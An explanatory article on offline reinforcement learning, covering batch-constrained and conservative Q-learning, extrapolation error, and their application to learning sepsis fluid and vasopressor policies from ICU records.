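# Batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning on fixed clinical records, and why policies learned from logged data can fail

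## Learning a treatment policy from a fixed set of patient records

Offline reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning that learns how to make a series of decisions from a fixed set of past decisions and their results, without testing new decisions during learning. In medicine, the past decisions are the treatments in hospital records, and the method learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing a treatment based on a patient's condition. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) chooses only among treatments that clinicians were likely to give to similar patients. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the estimated value of treatments that rarely appear in the records. Both of these offline methods modify Q-learning, an older algorithm that can learn poor policies when it cannot collect new data.

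### Sepsis treatment as a sequence of decisions

Much of the medical work on these methods concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the severe form, intravenous fluid alone no longer keeps blood pressure up, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality at over 40 percent. Doctors traditionally give fluid first and then add vasopressors if the pressure stays low. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) explains that fluid returns more blood to the heart, giving it more to pump, while common vasopressors such as norepinephrine stimulate the heart muscle and raise the resistance of the blood vessels. There is still no agreement on how much of each to give. Doctors revise the doses over several days, and each choice changes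 the patient's condition before the next, so the problem suits reinforcement learning better than a one-off prediction.

The standard version of the task goes back to *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). In it, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system called the AI Clinician on MIMIC-III, an anonymised, open-access database of more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. An overlapping team had already applied deep reinforcement learning to sepsis in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), but later researchers copied the 2018 design. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists thirteen earlier studies, all of which use MIMIC-III. Eleven of them divide the records into 4-hour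 windows, as the AI Clinician did, and one of those eleven also tried 1-hour windows.

Each window is one step of the problem, and the state is the description of the patient used to choose a treatment. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the AI Clinician's developers sorted every 4-hour block of 17,083 patients' records into one of 750 clusters, and each cluster is a state. Sun and Tang start from 38 features, including heart rate, lactate, creatinine, age and weight, and use a recurrent neural network to compress the patient's history up to that point into 128 numbers. Both methods assume the Markov property, which means that, given the present state and treatment, earlier records don't help to predict what comes next. A problem of this form is called a Markov decision process.

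The action is the treatment given in one window. Researchers sort the total fluid volume and the highest vasopressor dose into five levels each, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. Sun and Tang use 4-hour windows and the following grid.

| Level | Intravenous fluid in 4 hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg per kg of body weight per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
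| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

They pair the state at the end of each window with the doses given in the next, so the measurements always precede the treatment.

The cohort varies with the inclusion rules. Sun and Tang use 18,377 intensive-care stays, of which 1,089 (5.9 percent) ended in death. Tang and colleagues use the same windows and 25 actions but include 19,287 patients.

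The reward is a number attached to each step, and it defines what the policy is to achieve. In the simplest version every step earns 0 except the last. Sun and Tang give 100 for survival and 0 for death. The AI Clinician's developers gave 100 and −100 and judged survival at 90 days, whereas Tang and colleagues look at 48 hours. Other researchers also reward progress along the way. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critical review of this field, set out one such reward, built from the SOFA score (a 0-to-24 scale of organ failure on which higher is worse) and from blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen:

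r = −0.025 · (1 if the SOFA score is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0) − 0.125 · (change in SOFA) − 2 · tanh(change in lactate)

The tanh function maps any change to a value between −1 and 1, and the last step adds 15 if the patient survives or subtracts 15 if the patient dies. If a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 6 while lactate falls from 4 to 3 mmol/L, the step earns 0.25 for the change in SOFA and about 1.52 for the change in lactate. With these constants, a one-unit fall in lactate is worth roughly as much as a twelve-point fall in SOFA, which is easy to miss in the formula. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended the plain survival reward, arguing that treatments which improve short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. Which reward serves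 patients best depends on the records as well as on medicine, and the choice of algorithm cannot settle it.

### Returns and Q-values

The return of a patient's record is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.99 in this task. The average record in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 steps. If a patient with a 14-step record survives, the reward of 100 at the last step gives a return of 100 × 0.99¹³, or about 87.8. If the patient dies, the return is 0. For evaluation, Sun and Tang set γ to 1, so that a survivor's return is 100 and the average return equals the percentage of patients who survive. Their score for the clinicians, 94.09, is therefore very close to the cohort's survival rate.

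A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the data, which in hospital records combines the habits of many doctors. Tang and colleagues put the average agreement among clinicians at about 57 percent. This disagreement is useful because if every doctor gave the same dose in the same state, the records would hold no evidence about any other dose.

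The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. In the survival-only version of the task, it is roughly the percentage chance of survival, discounted slightly for delay. Someone who knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could choose the best treatment in any state by picking the one with the highest Q-value. Q-learning tries to estimate those values directly.

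### The Q-learning update

The algorithm works through the data one transition at a time. A transition consists of a state s, the action a that the clinician took, the reward r, and the next state s′. For each one, the algorithm adjusts a single estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · ( r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The target, r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. The learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

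Suppose a patient gets a little fluid and no vasopressor, and the current Q-value of that choice is 80. The patient lives through the window, so the reward is 0, and the largest of the 25 Q-values in the next state is 90. The target is 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. With η = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, from 80 to 80.91. The last window of a record has no next state, so the target is 100 or 0. Real outcomes therefore enter the calculation only at the ends of records, and repeated updates carry them back, window by window, to the early decisions.

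In every window except the last, the target therefore contains another estimate. Training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping (in statistics, the word instead means resampling a dataset to measure uncertainty). Bootstrapping lets the algorithm combine parts of different patients' histories. For example, one patient may reach a certain state through a good early choice but die after a bad later one, while another patient in the same state receives a better dose and survives. The algorithm can then still credit the early choice. However, an error in one state's Q-value also becomes part of the target for the states that lead to it.

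Because of the maximum, the update estimates the value of a policy that always picks the dose with the highest estimated Q-value, whether or not any clinician gave that dose. If the update instead used the Q-value of the dose the clinician actually gave in the next window, it would estimate the value of the clinicians' own policy, using only recorded doses.

With 750 states and 25 actions, a table of 18,750 numbers can hold every Q-value. A state made of 128 continuous numbers needs a neural network, which takes the state as input and returns 25 Q-values. Training then reduces the squared gap between prediction and target over many recorded transitions:

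( r + γ · maxₐ′ Q_target(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

Q_target comes from a target network, a second copy of the network that lags behind the first. Without the copy, every update to the network would also change the target it is trained to match. Some implementations refresh the copy periodically, for example every 1,000 iterations, while Sun and Tang blend the new weights into it gradually. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, that such approximations violate the assumptions behind the proofs that Q-learning converges, although large networks do tend to converge in practice. The lag makes training more stable but doesn't make the target correct, since the copy contains the same kind of estimate.

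### Learning without new data

Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that it can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced, such as old hospital records. But off-policy methods usually keep collecting data while they learn. In the ordinary version that Levine and colleagues describe, the current policy acts, the resulting transitions go into a replay buffer, and the algorithm trains on the whole buffer before acting again. The buffer holds transitions from every policy so far, including the latest. Offline learning instead fills the buffer with existing records at the start and adds no new transitions. This takes only a small change to the code, but it removes the only step in which a wrong Q-value could be checked against a real outcome.

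Letting the algorithm explore would mean experimenting on patients. The usual way to explore is to take a random action now and then and otherwise the one that currently looks best. In the sepsis task, a random action is any of 25 dose pairs, so a patient whose blood pressure is fine might get two litres of fluid and the highest vasopressor level, and one in shock might get no fluid or vasopressor. The actions that look best are hardly safer early on, when the Q-values still mean very little. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a partly trained policy, and note that clinicians would find even a fully trained one hard to accept. A clinical trial is different because it compares a few treatments that doctors have chosen in advance and regard as defensible. Komorowski and colleagues stressed that they had evaluated the AI Clinician only on past records and that it was nowhere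 near ready to recommend doses directly to patients.

### Behaviour cloning as the baseline

Behaviour cloning is a much simpler way to get a policy from the same records, and it needs no Q-values. It treats the clinician's action as the right answer and trains an ordinary classifier to predict it from the state. Luo and colleagues use a recurrent network for this. Sun and Tang use nearest neighbours. They find the recorded states most similar to a given state, and the probability of each dose is the fraction of those states in which it was given.

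Cloning ignores reward. It copies the treatment of patients who died as closely as the treatment of patients who lived, so it reproduces harmful habits that are common in the records. An offline reinforcement learning method also uses the outcomes and should be able to do better. If it cannot beat the clone, its added complexity has brought no benefit. Luo and colleagues nevertheless found that a notable number of studies left out supervised baselines such as cloning, and that many also lacked a sanity check such as a random policy.

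In Sun and Tang's 4-hour data, the clone's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a true example of a dose above a false one, is 0.95 when all predictions are pooled but 0.81 when each dose category counts equally. Sun and Tang caution that the imbalance between common and rare doses inflates the first figure and can depress the second. The gap still suggests that rare doses are harder to predict, and those are the doses for which an offline method depends most on an accurate estimate of what clinicians tend to do.

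Small errors also accumulate. Levine and colleagues cite a known result about a clone trained on perfect advice that still makes mistakes with probability ε in states like those in its training data. Over H decisions, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If experts could also label the correct actions in the states that the clone itself reaches, the bound would grow only with Hε. For 14 decisions and an error rate of 2 percent, H²ε is 3.9 and Hε is 0.28. One mistake can take the patient into a condition that the training data do not cover, where the 2 percent no longer applies and further mistakes become likely. These are worst-case bounds, and a patient who gets slightly too much fluid will often return to a condition that the data cover. Any policy learned offline can still drift in this way, and one designed to depart from the clinicians' decisions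 has more opportunities to do so.

### Treatments that nobody recorded

To improve on the clinicians, a policy must sometimes choose different treatments, and the records contain little evidence about those alternatives. Records of 17,083 patients at about 14 steps each make roughly 240,000 windows, an average of about 13 for each combination of the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 actions. But the windows are spread unevenly. Low fluid with no vasopressor is the most frequent choice in Tang and colleagues' cohort, while large fluid volumes are rarer and go to a more varied group of patients, so many combinations must have few records or none.

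The AI Clinician's developers manually restricted the system to actions that clinicians had taken relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended dose more than 5 percent of the time. In the other 237, they had chosen it at most 5 percent of the time, which is only a dozen or so of the few hundred windows in an average state.

Plain Q-learning has no such restriction. Each update takes the maximum over all 25 Q-values in the next state, including those for unsupported actions, which have few or no records in similar states. The neural network extrapolates these values from other doses and other patients, and their error is called extrapolation error. If one of them is the largest of the 25, it goes into the target, and its error can spread to other Q-values.

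## How extrapolation error arises and spreads

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and introduced BCQ as a remedy. They trace the error to absent data, biased transition estimates, and training that gives the wrong records the most weight. Because the error enters through the target, it can distort even the Q-value of an ordinary dose that hundreds of patients received.

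### Three causes

The simplest cause is missing data. When no record pairs a state with a particular action, no training target corrects the Q-value for that pair, and without enough similar records the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if the highest vasopressor doses in a dataset all went to patients in shock, a network trained on it has little basis for estimating their effect on a patient with normal blood pressure.

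Q-learning can also misjudge actions that do appear in the records, because a few outcomes may not reflect what usually happens. Suppose a dose stabilises 60 percent of patients in some state, but only two patients in the records received it. There is a 36 percent chance that both stabilised, and Q-learning would then treat the dose as always effective. Fujimoto and colleagues call this model bias. It shrinks as records of a dose accumulate, so it is worst for doses that clinicians rarely give.

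The remaining cause is a mismatch in training. The loss is an average over the recorded transitions, so a dose that makes up 1 percent of the windows has about 1 percent of the weight. The network can fit that dose badly while barely increasing the loss. If the learned policy then chooses it often, the policy depends on the value estimates that had the least influence on training. Giving extra weight to records that match the learned policy helps only where such records exist.

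### Q-learning on a batch solves a different problem

When a table holds the Q-values, it is possible to work out exactly what Q-learning converges to on a fixed dataset, or batch. Theorem 1 in the paper states that it finds the optimal Q-values of a different Markov decision process, one built from the batch itself. This process has the same states and actions as the real one, but its transition probabilities are the recorded frequencies:

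p_B(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

In the batch, N(s, a, s′) is the number of times action a in state s led to s′, and N(s, a) is the number of times action a was taken in state s. If N(s, a) is zero, the action leads to an extra terminal state, and the reward is the initial table value for (s, a).

Drawing transitions at random from the batch produces next states with these frequencies, so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning applies to the new process. Q-learning never updates the value of a state-action pair that is missing from the batch, so the pair keeps its initial value, as if the patient's record ended there with a reward equal to that value.

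The initial value is arbitrary, yet the policy compares it with values learned from real outcomes. The AI Clinician's rewards are 100 for survival and −100 for death. If the table starts at 0 and 30 percent of patients in a state survive whichever recorded dose they get, those doses have values near −40. Every untried dose still has a value of 0, so the policy chooses one of those instead. Sun and Tang's rewards of 100 and 0 describe the same medical goal, but they would give the recorded doses values near 30, and the policy would avoid the untried ones.

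A neural network's estimates for unrecorded doses move away from their initial values during training because its 25 outputs share most of their weights. Each update for a recorded dose also shifts the estimates for unrecorded ones, and the records contain no outcomes for checking those shifts.

### How the error reaches earlier states

Let ε(s, a) be the true value of an action under a policy π minus the value computed from the batch, so that a negative ε means an overestimate. Fujimoto and colleagues derive an equation for it that has the same recursive form as the equation for a Q-value:

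ε(s, a) = Σₛ′ [ p(s′ | s, a) − p_B(s′ | s, a) ] · [ r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q_B(s′, a′) ] + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) ε(s′, a′)

The first long sum is new error, which comes from the difference between the real and recorded transition probabilities, and the second is error carried back from the states that follow.

For example, suppose the dose that stabilises 60 percent of patients stabilised both patients in the records. Suppose also that the values estimated from the batch are 90 for the stable state and 50 for the state of patients who get worse. The recorded frequencies give the dose a value of 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. The real probabilities give 0.99 × (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50), or about 73.3, so the new error is −15.8. If the stable state's value of 90 is itself 10 points too high, that adds another 0.99 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.9 points to the overestimate, and the dose is overrated by about 21.8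 points.

Discounting does little to shrink an error as it spreads to earlier steps. In a 14-step record, a 10-point error at the last step can still cause an 8.8-point error at the first if the patient is certain to follow that path.

The equation also shows that the error in a policy's value is zero for all possible rewards only if the recorded and real transition probabilities match for every state and action the policy visits. If an action always had the same result in a given state, one record of each state-action pair would be enough. Patients' responses vary, so an exact match may require infinitely many records.

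### Why the maximum produces overestimates

Extrapolation error can be positive or negative, but the maximum in the Q-learning target favours overestimates, so even errors that average zero bias the target upwards. Suppose all 25 doses in a state have a true value of 80, and each estimate has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The largest of the 25 estimates is then on average 9.8 points too high. If new errors of this size arise in every window, the excess grows with each step backwards and reaches about 94 points in the tenth window from the end, on a scale where certain survival is worth at most 100. This is an extreme case, since errors in neighbouring states tend to be alike and common doses have smaller ones, but the bias is in the same direction in milder cases.

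Taking the maximum also tends to select the actions with the least data. Suppose again that all doses are equally good, but the estimates for five well-recorded doses have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while those for the other twenty have errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will then almost always belong to one of the twenty.

With a neural network, Q-values can grow without limit. Suppose the network extrapolates so that its estimate for some unrecorded action in the next state is always 5 percent higher than the Q-value being trained. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of updates multiplies that Q-value by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. After 100 rounds, it is roughly 48 times as large.

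### Why new data correct the error

These overestimates do much less harm when the algorithm collects its own data. It tries the action it overrates, records the real outcome, and lowers its estimate. The errors can even be useful because they lead the algorithm to try unfamiliar actions, a strategy known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. With a fixed dataset, the policy can keep favouring an overrated action because training adds no new records of what the action does.

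Methods for continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, can drift from the data in another way. They usually train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their Q-values. Training keeps adjusting the actor to raise the critic's estimate. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the drift on simulated robot tasks. They started three actors from the same weights and marked out a region expected to hold 95 percent of a behaviour clone's actions. After training, an actor that only cloned the data chose 6.8 percent of its actions outside that region. Two actors that also used a critic chose 16.8 and 31.3 percent outside it, and their critics tended to give higher estimates for those actions. Actions outside the region aren't necessarily bad, but the critic has less evidence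 about them.

### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the failure with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic version of Q-learning. Their main task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards. In each experiment, a DDPG agent trained only on data collected by another DDPG agent. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and measured the average reward over ten test episodes every 5,000 steps. Because the task was a simulation, they could also check the critic's Q-value estimates. They ran the learned policy from 100 state-action pairs in the data to the end of the episode and compared the returns with the estimates.

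They used three kinds of dataset:

- **Final buffer.** One agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, to cover a wide range of states and actions. A new agent then learned from all million transitions.
- **Concurrent.** Two agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing buffer, but only one of them acted and added data.
- **Imitation.** The researchers trained 15 agents, kept the best five as experts, and had each expert record a million transitions for a new agent.

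In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. This happened even with the varied data in the final buffer. The offline agent also did poorly in tests on other simulated robots.

The concurrent experiment isolates the cause best. Both agents used the same algorithm and transitions, yet there was a large gap in performance between them in every trial, and only the passive agent's values diverged. The agents differed in their starting weights and in which of them collected the data. When the active agent overrated an action, it tried the action, and both agents received the result, which could correct the error. When the passive agent overrated a different action, the active agent had no particular reason to try it, so the data might not correct that error.

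### Why expert data did not help

When the agent learned from expert data, its value estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn. An expert does nearly the same thing whenever it meets the same state, so its records contain very little about other actions and even less about failure. Nothing in the data therefore corrects estimates that are too high for bad actions. The offline agent soon began to choose actions that the expert would not have taken, because the critic overestimated their value. Behaviour cloning did best on this dataset because it only had to copy the expert's actions.

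A small example in the paper's appendix shows the problem and can be worked through by hand. It has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in s₀ earns a reward of 1 and leads to s₁, and every other choice earns nothing. The best policy takes a₁ in s₀, then a₀ in s₁ to return to s₀. The dataset contains only these two transitions.

Fujimoto and colleagues apply an older technique that estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded uses of the same action in similar states. Each action has only one record, so it gets the same value in both states. At γ = 0.99, the estimated value is 50.25 for a₁ and 49.75 for a₀. Both values are correct for the recorded state-action pairs, but they also make a₁ look better in s₁, where it earns nothing. The policy therefore chooses a₁ every time, which makes it useless even though it was learned from perfect demonstrations.

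This technique at least uses only recorded actions in its targets. If the targets took the maximum over both actions, as in ordinary Q-learning, the estimated value of a₁ would rise to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, about twice the true value. By the same reasoning, a hospital where every doctor follows one excellent protocol would produce poor data for Q-learning, even though its patients would do well.

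### Large and varied data

Standard methods do not always fail offline. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained them on logged data from 60 Atari video games and often got better players than the deep Q-network (DQN) that had produced the data. A DQN is the neural-network version of Q-learning with a target network. For each game, the researchers trained five DQN agents online and saved all 50 million transitions that each agent experienced, from its first random moves to the end of training.

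They then trained new agents on these records without restricting the agents to recorded actions or penalising unsupported ones. In the scores below, 0 percent is the score of a random player and 100 percent is that of the fully trained online DQN.

| Offline method | Median score over 60 games | Games in which it beat the online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original version | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
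| QR-DQN, which estimates the spread of returns as well as the mean | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM, which trains on random mixtures of many Q-value estimates | 123.8% | 49 |

Changing only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, raised DQN's performance from below the online player's to above it. The choice of algorithm also mattered when Agarwal and colleagues reran the final-buffer experiment on three simulated robot tasks. They added TD3, a successor of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. TD3 clearly beat both the offline DDPG agent and the agent that had collected the data, and did about as well as BCQ. So part of the original failure came from DDPG's weak protection against overestimates. The rerun did not cover the concurrent or expert data.

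Agarwal and colleagues attribute their success on Atari largely to the size and variety of the data, and they tested both on subsets of the games. With a random tenth of the records, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the online DQN in most of five games. With 1 percent, or 500,000 transitions, performance collapsed and training sometimes diverged. The AI Clinician's records contain about half as many windows, although a game screen and a patient's measurements are hard to compare. Data quality mattered less. Offline agents trained only on data from the first tenth of the DQN's training, when it still played badly, usually beat the best policy in those data.

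One likely reason standard methods do so well on these records is that a Q-learning agent generated them. The agent kept trying actions that it overrated at the time, so the data contain the outcomes of many mistakes that another Q-learning agent is prone to make. Clinicians don't test implausible doses in this way. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) instead used Atari data from a single partly trained policy, and standard methods did poorly.

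The offline Atari agents got worse if they trained for too long, and Agarwal and colleagues chose when to stop by testing them in the real game. Researchers can't choose a stopping point for a sepsis policy this way, because that would mean testing it on patients.

Coverage therefore depends on whether the data contain the actions that the learned policy might come to prefer, in the states where it would prefer them, and not just on the number of records. On two very simple robot tasks, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup found that even DDPG learned well from only 5,000 random steps, because random movement covered the possibilities. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, explains that nothing about one policy's return can be inferred from another policy's return alone. The Atari results show that good pieces of different records can add up to a better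 policy, so the tutorial's conclusion that no algorithm can outperform the behaviour in the dataset without further interaction is too strong as a general rule. It does hold if the data lack those pieces.

### Is value estimation still the main bottleneck?

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested whether inaccurate Q-values are still what holds offline learning back. It separately varied the amount of data for learning the values and for learning the policy, in 15,488 training runs across eight kinds of task. The method for turning values into a policy usually mattered more than the method for learning the values, except in a large maze with long routes and rare rewards, where learning the values was the harder part. Copying recorded actions with more weight on the good ones often failed to make full use of the values. Training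 the policy directly to choose actions with higher Q-values, while staying close to the data, generally worked better.

They also continued training some agents online and measured how far the agents' actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the actions got closer to the expert's only in states that the policy itself reached, and not in states like those in the dataset. Poor choices in unfamiliar states were thus often a bigger problem than poor choices in familiar ones.

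These findings don't show that extrapolation error is harmless, because all the value-learning methods in the study already avoid unsupported actions in their targets. The findings also apply only partly to sepsis, where turning values into a policy just means picking the highest-valued of 25 possible doses. Unfamiliar patient states are still a danger.

Errors can build up even with excellent coverage. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, gave standard offline methods up to a billion transitions on four hard robot tasks, and none of the methods solved all four. To find out why, they built a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered the states and actions evenly, so unsupported actions could not explain any errors.

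One experiment compared ordinary DQN with a version whose target adds up 64 recorded rewards before it uses an estimated Q-value. Both fitted their own targets about equally well, but the ordinary version's Q-values were much further from the true values, and they got worse with distance from the end of the episode. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the Q-values are right. Larger networks and other learning rates helped little.

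A sepsis record has only about 14 four-hour steps, so this effect should be much weaker there, although one-hour windows would give the same stay about 56. Targets that span several recorded steps have their own drawback, because they credit an action with the results of what clinicians did next, even where a better continuation was available. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

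Other work from 2026 still treats value estimation as the central problem. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how value estimates generalise as a fundamental bottleneck for agents that must reach a given goal, and reports that standard networks overgeneralised in a maze under several training methods. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same spread of error through bootstrapping that researchers identified in 2019. Together, the studies suggest that once a method avoids unsupported actions, estimating values accurately is no longer the only obstacle. For a short task with a few hundred thousand records and many rare doses, avoiding unsupported actions is still the first requirement.

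Lin and colleagues trained an actor purely by behaviour cloning, let it propose several actions, and used a separately trained critic only to pick the best one. Across 30 simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate of one common offline method from 47.9 to 68.5 percent. Even a critic trained by plain Q-learning worked well, since it only had to rank actions that resembled the recorded ones. BCQ had already combined a model of the recorded actions with a Q-network in this way in 2019.

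## How batch-constrained Q-learning works and where it breaks

Ordinary Q-learning fails offline because the maximum in its target covers every action, whether or not any record supports it. BCQ still bootstraps, but it takes the maximum over fewer actions. Most of its strengths and faults come from how it chooses those actions.

### The tabular rule

When a table holds the Q-values, an action is on the list for a state if the records contain it in that state. Fujimoto and colleagues call this version BCQL. For each recorded transition, it makes the following update:

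Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

When batch-constrained Q-learning computes the value of the next state s′, it takes the maximum over only the actions a′ for which (s′, a′) appears in the batch. The finished policy likewise picks the highest-valued action among those recorded in the patient's state.

An untried dose with a starting value of 0 can no longer be chosen over recorded doses valued at −40, because the rule excludes it from the comparison. The rule also fixes the two-state example in which perfect demonstrations led to a useless policy. That batch contains only one action per state, a₁ in s₀ and a₀ in s₁, so the policy has to alternate between the two actions, which is optimal.

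### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees use two definitions. A policy is batch-constrained if every state-action pair it can reach is in the batch. A batch is coherent if every next state in it has a recorded action, unless the episode ends there. Complete patient records are coherent because each window leads to the next one in the same record.

| Theorem | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
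| 2 | Deterministic transitions | Whatever the rewards, a policy's value is free of extrapolation error if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. Such a policy exists if the batch is also coherent and contains the starting state. |
| 3 | Unlimited samples of every state-action pair from the real environment, and a suitably shrinking learning rate | BCQL converges to the optimal Q-values. |
| 4 | Deterministic transitions, a coherent batch, unlimited resampling of the recorded transitions, and a suitably shrinking learning rate | BCQL converges to the best batch-constrained policy. |

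"Suitably shrinking" means that the learning rates have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum. Theorem 3 provides little reassurance offline, because with unlimited data every action is on record, so the constraint removes nothing and ordinary Q-learning also converges.

Theorem 4 is more useful because it doesn't require the batch to cover every action. Its proof uses the fact that in a deterministic problem, one record of a state-action pair shows exactly what that action does in that state. The process built from the batch therefore agrees with the real one on every recorded pair, and a policy that uses only those pairs has the same value in both. Coherence ensures that such a policy never arrives in a state without a recorded action.

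Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that BCQL will match or beat the behaviour policy from any state in the batch, but their theorem compares BCQL only with policies that stay within the batch. If clinicians sometimes give an excellent dose that is missing from the records, the theorem doesn't guarantee that BCQL will do as well as they do.

Suppose clinicians tried each of ten doses on two patients in the same state, and every dose has a true success rate of 60 percent at stabilising patients. The chance that at least one dose stabilised both of its patients is about 99 percent, and BCQL would value that dose as if it never failed.

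The tabular rule also fails when states are detailed. If 128 continuous numbers describe a patient, almost no two windows share a state. Each state then has only one recorded action, and BCQL can only copy it. To do more, the algorithm has to estimate which actions are plausible in a state from the actions recorded in similar states.

### The version for continuous actions

The neural-network version, BCQ proper, makes this judgement with a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data. Fujimoto and colleagues designed BCQ for simulated robots, whose actions are continuous forces. The generative model is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a recorded state and action into a short random vector, and its decoder rebuilds the action from the state and that vector. Training reduces the rebuilding error and pulls the vectors towards a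 standard normal distribution. After training, the decoder can turn any state and a random vector into a plausible action for that state. BCQ clips each number in the vector to between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps the results closer to familiar actions.

To compute the target for a recorded transition, BCQ goes through four steps:

1. The generative model proposes n = 10 actions for the next state.
2. A perturbation network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ in either direction. Its training pushes it towards adjustments that raise the Q-value.
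3. Two Q-networks estimate the value of each adjusted action, and BCQ combines the estimates as λ · (the lower one) + (1 − λ) · (the higher one), with λ = 0.75.
4. The highest combined value, discounted and added to the reward, becomes the target for both Q-networks.

When the trained policy acts, it again samples ten actions, adjusts them, and takes the one that the first Q-network rates highest.

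The perturbation adds some variety to BCQ's candidate actions without requiring a huge number of samples. The weighted minimum accounts for uncertainty about the future. Suppose the two networks value one action at 100 and 64 and another at 80 and 78. A plain average would rank the first action higher, 82 to 79. The weighted minimum gives 73 and 78.5, so BCQ bases its target on the second. The networks' estimates tend to differ most where data are sparse, so the weighted minimum steers the policy towards states that the batch covers well.

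The number of sampled actions, n, and the limit on how far each can be adjusted, Φ, determine where BCQ falls between imitation and Q-learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy takes whatever action the generative model proposes, which is behaviour cloning. As n grows without limit and Φ expands to the full range of actions, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning. A larger n loosens the constraint even if Φ stays at 0. A kind of action that makes up 1 percent of the model's proposals appears in a set of 10 samples about a tenth of the time but almost always appears in a set of 1,000, where BCQ can select it if it has the highest estimated value.

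Fujimoto and colleagues varied Φ on data from expert robots. As they raised it, performance clearly fell and the value estimates became less stable. The best Φ is presumably larger for data that contain useful exploration.

### The discrete version and its threshold

Sepsis researchers usually work with 25 dose pairs, and a classifier can give a probability for each of them, so there is no need to sample. In their Atari benchmark, Fujimoto and colleagues replaced the sampling and perturbation with a threshold τ. If G(a | s) is the behaviour model's estimate of how likely action a is in state s, BCQ allows the actions that satisfy

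G(a | s) / maxₐ̂ G(â | s) > τ

and the policy picks the allowed action with the highest Q-value. With τ = 0.3, a dose must be more than 30 percent as likely as the likeliest dose in that state. The target uses the same restriction:

r + γ · Q_target(s′, a*), where a* is the allowed action with the highest Q(s′, a)

The current network selects the action and the target network estimates its value, a technique called Double DQN. This reduces overestimation because an action needs a high estimate from both networks to inflate the target. The behaviour model is an ordinary behaviour clone trained at the same time on the same transitions.

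At τ = 0, every action with a positive probability passes, and the algorithm is Q-learning. At the other end of the scale, only the likeliest action remains, and the algorithm is an imitator whose Q-values no longer influence its choices. (With the strict inequality above, nothing at all would pass at exactly τ = 1, so some versions use "at least τ" instead.)

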